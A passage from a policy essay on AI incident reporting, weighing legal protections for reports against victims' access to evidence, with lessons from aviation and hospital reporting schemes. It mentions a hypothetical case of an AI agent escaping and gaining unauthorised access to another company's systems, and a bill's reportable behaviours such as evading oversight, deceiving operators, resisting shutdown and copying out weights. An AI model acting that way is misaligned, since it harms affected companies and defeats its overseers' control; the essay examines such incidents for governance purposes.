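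Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replies that a well-designed system lowers the risk of litigation. A company in court must show that it acted reasonably, and one that learned from reported incidents and made improvements has documents to prove it.

Her reply holds for companies that act on what they record. The log would help the developer's defence if the developer had repaired the server on 17 February, but it would help the plaintiff if the developer had done nothing. Companies that expect to fix their problems therefore have a reason to keep good records. Those that expect to leave many problems unfixed have a reason to write little, even though theirs are the records a regulator most needs.

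A legal duty to keep records would discourage developers from writing less down, because a missing record would itself be a violation, as it is for brokers. Automatic logs also limit what staff can leave out, because they capture an agent's commands whether or not anyone wants them to. But they don't capture why an engineer thought a connection was harmless, so fear of lawsuits is most likely to keep human judgements out of the record.

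Companies may also avoid looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has an incentive to do it badly or skip it. They add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing.

### Investigations run by lawyers

In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), an opponent generally cannot see what an employee told the company's lawyer, but can ask the employee what happened.

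Companies often hire security investigators through a law firm so that the investigators' report falls under one of these protections. This doesn't always work. After hackers stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers, a federal court ordered the bank in 2020 to give the plaintiffs its investigators' report. The bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway, and had shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators.

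A company can avoid that outcome by having no report. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods draw on interviews with more than 60 people who work on cyber incidents, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often discourage investigators from putting recommendations or even findings in writing, and restrict access to whatever the investigators do write. These findings are better evidence for the litigation argument than the Google cases, because much of an AI developer's work after one of its agents escapes is investigating a break-in.

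### Five kinds of protection

People use the term "safe harbour" for several different protections, and some cost victims far more than others.

California and New York already exempt incident reports from public-records law, which stops journalists and competitors from obtaining them through public-records requests. The exemption does not by itself stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy.

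Preservation of privilege deals with a narrower problem. A company that shows a privileged document to an outsider, including a government agency, usually loses the privilege. A law can let a developer share its lawyers' findings with a regulator without losing it. Such a law does not make ordinary engineering documents privileged.

If the law bars the use of a report in lawsuits, a victim can still sue but must prove the case with other evidence.

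A bar on use by regulators prevents an agency from basing a fine on a report that reveals a violation. This addresses the fear of penalties, which Wei and Heim found discourages reporting.

Immunity for the underlying conduct goes furthest, because the company would owe nothing for the incident even if the victim could prove negligence. Banks that file suspicious activity reports are protected only from lawsuits over the reporting. The IAPS paper on responsible reporting also proposes a safe harbour much narrower than immunity for the incident, covering liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

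### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, combines the first four protections. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, he wants the government to have the information to act quickly when a highly capable system goes wrong.

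The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and so which developers the law covers. These developers would have to report:

- behaviour in which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of model weights, credible attempts at theft, and signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
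- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks on important systems, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer reasonably believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
- near misses, and anything else the secretary adds by regulation.

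The March incident in the invented case would probably qualify because the agent gained unauthorised access, even though nobody was hurt. The bill excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model isn't in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in production.

The bill defines near misses more narrowly than the federal practices do. An event counts only if one of the listed incidents was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or the public, and failed to happen for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. Suppose a filter fails and a model gives a user most of the steps for making a pathogen, but the user is a curious student with no laboratory. Only luck prevented harm, so the developer might have to report the event. If the filter had blocked the answer, this clause would not apply.

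The evasive behaviour category has the opposite problem, because it sets no threshold of seriousness. Read literally, it could require a report every time an agent tries to get around a restriction, and that might happen thousands of times a day at a large developer. Thierer's objection to sweeping requirements would then be fair. But the secretary would have to minimise undue burdens as far as practicable, and so could group or exclude trivial cases.

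A developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has occurred. The secretary could shorten this period and would have to require faster reports of imminent or continuing risks of serious harm. Reports would have to describe the event, its known or suspected causes and its implications for security or safety, and give the date the developer discovered it. The developer would send updates as it learned more. California and New York don't require the discovery date.

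The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could therefore cost up to $60 million, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act.

### What the bill would keep out of court

Section (d) would exempt reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws and preserve any privilege. No one could use a report, or material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it, against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative proceeding. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Congress used very similar wording in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure.

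The bill makes three exceptions. Agencies could use a report to respond to a danger, and the secretary could use it to enforce the reporting duty. The developer would also remain liable for the incident if someone can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

Suppose the agent in the March incident also corrupted the other company's ordering system, which cost that company $3 million in sales. If the company sued the developer, these rules would apply to its evidence.

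| Evidence | Could the company use it? |
|---|---|
| The developer's report to the Commerce Department | No |
| Emails written only to prepare that report | No |
| A memo to the developer's lawyers | Probably not, because of privilege |
| The incident log, with the entry of 16 February | Yes, because staff wrote it in the ordinary course of their work |
| The developer's network logs and server settings | Yes, if they still exist |
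| Testimony from the engineer who dismissed the February connection | Yes |
| The company's own server logs and accounts | Yes |

The company could trace the attack with its own logs and show its losses from its accounts. It could use the incident log to prove that the developer had seen a sign of the problem two weeks earlier, and would otherwise depend on the engineer's memory.

So the bill would make developers less afraid to report but do little about their fear of writing things down. A root cause analysis that engineers use to repair the server would not have the "sole purpose" of informing the government, so a plaintiff could obtain it unless it was privileged. A cautious developer might write a frank analysis for the Commerce Department and a less candid one for its own engineers, even though the engineers need the frank one more.

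The protection also covers only the developer, so the bill does not bar the use of a report in a case against the engineer who wrote it. It is unclear how far investigators could follow up on a report. If a prosecutor learned of an incident from a report and then subpoenaed the incident log, the developer would argue that the prosecutor had not obtained the log independently.

The bill does not require developers to keep records. The secretary could demand a developer's books and records to check whether it had complied, a stronger inspection power than California has, but a developer that had already deleted its logs could not hand them over.

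Moran introduced the bill on 25 June 2026 as H.R. 9477. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). By late August it had gained two Democratic co-sponsors but had not received a vote, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

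The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring predicts pressure for laws on frontier AI safety but calls their scope and timing uncertain, because the president's party will not control Congress.

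The White House may offer some protection sooner. In November, its AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. The request might influence federal agencies, but it could not stop a victim or a state from suing.

### What aviation shows

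Supporters of incident reporting often cite aviation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited it in October when he proposed a small international trial of AI incident reporting, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Aviation owes much of its safety record to the systematic study of accidents and incidents, according to an essay from the AI Incident Database.

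The main American scheme for confidential reports grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports a year later. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can still be found in violation, but normally avoids a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in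 violation within the previous five years.

The scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early years and more than 8,000 a month recently. Air traffic grew over that period, and electronic filing made reporting easier, so the increase doesn't show how much the protection contributed.

Denmark offers a clearer comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for aviation staff, kept the reports confidential and protected staff from punishment if they reported promptly. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after, according to the Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines and regulators. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from other, often less serious events. Growth in air traffic cannot explain the increase, but nobody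 can separate the effect of the duty to report from that of the protection, because the law introduced both together.

It is much harder to measure how much safer this made flying. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Better engines, simulators and collision-warning systems followed. Incident reports probably helped regulators choose some of these improvements, but no one can say how much of the fall in deaths is due to the reports. Voluntary reports also cannot show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

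Reports also don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data showing 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years.

### What hospitals show

In 2005 Congress created a similar system for hospitals. They can voluntarily report errors to specialised patient safety organisations, and the law keeps most of this material out of lawsuits. The law doesn't protect medical records or other documents that exist for separate reasons. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and 80% of those said that its feedback had helped prevent further harm. The 80% figure reflects the opinions of hospitals that chose to take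 part and doesn't measure patient safety.

The inspector general also reviewed patients' records and found that about 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed by their care in October 2008, just before the first of these organisations opened, and 25% in October 2018. The two reviews are not perfectly comparable, and other studies found larger improvements for some conditions, but these figures don't suggest that the law greatly reduced harm overall.

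Hospital staff reported only about 14% of the harmful events in the 2008 sample. The main reason was that they did not recognise the others as something to report, not that they feared lawsuits. The engineer who mistook an attempted escape for a glitch made the same kind of error, and legal protection would not have prevented it.

Pennsylvania's compulsory scheme for reporting medical incidents covers near misses and collects more than 250,000 reports a year. The reports are confidential, but a hospital must write to a patient within seven days about an event that seriously harmed them. By law, this letter is not an admission of liability.

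### Protection that hides negligence

Broad protection for incident records can leave victims without the evidence they need. In a Florida case, a hospital placed its incident reports in its patient safety system and refused to give them to the family of a badly injured patient. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that federal law did not protect records that state law required the hospital to keep. Without that limit, a hospital could have withheld required records by filing them in its patient safety system.

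A safe harbour can also weaken a regulator. Under an FAA voluntary disclosure programme, companies that disclosed a violation and fixed it could avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to report that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying the aircraft for several days, and an FAA supervisor let it. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, and the airline later paid $7.5 million. The programme was meant for violations that had stopped, so the fault lay in the FAA's failure to check, not in the rules.

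The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a proposed federal framework. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would help victims but also give developers more reason to write less down.

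Some incentives for candour would not reduce victims' rights. The IAPS paper suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Someone would have to judge their good faith, and the deposit would have to be large to matter to a company with billions in revenue. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* by Dixon and Frase (2024) proposes combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, so that regulators do not rely only on developers' candour.

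GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for candid, early reporting. A pilot is sensible because aviation and medicine provide much stronger evidence for protecting reports than for any particular gain in safety. GovAI's proposals for independent investigations and preserved data would make a safe harbour less dangerous, since investigators could establish the facts without relying on the protected report.

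The pilot should protect what staff would otherwise leave out, such as an engineer's opinion of what went wrong. In return, the developer would have to report early, keep its raw logs and warn the victims. It should not get immunity for the incident, and victims should still be able to obtain the logs.

Outside reviewers could test whether the pilot worked by checking a random sample of raw agent runs against the incident log, before the pilot and again a year later. Counting reports would not be enough, because a rise could mean more incidents instead of more candour. If the log contained four out of ten escapes in the sample before the pilot and eight out of ten afterwards, the pilot might have helped. With so few frontier developers, though, better monitoring could explain the same result, so the reviewers would also need to compare companies inside and outside the pilot.
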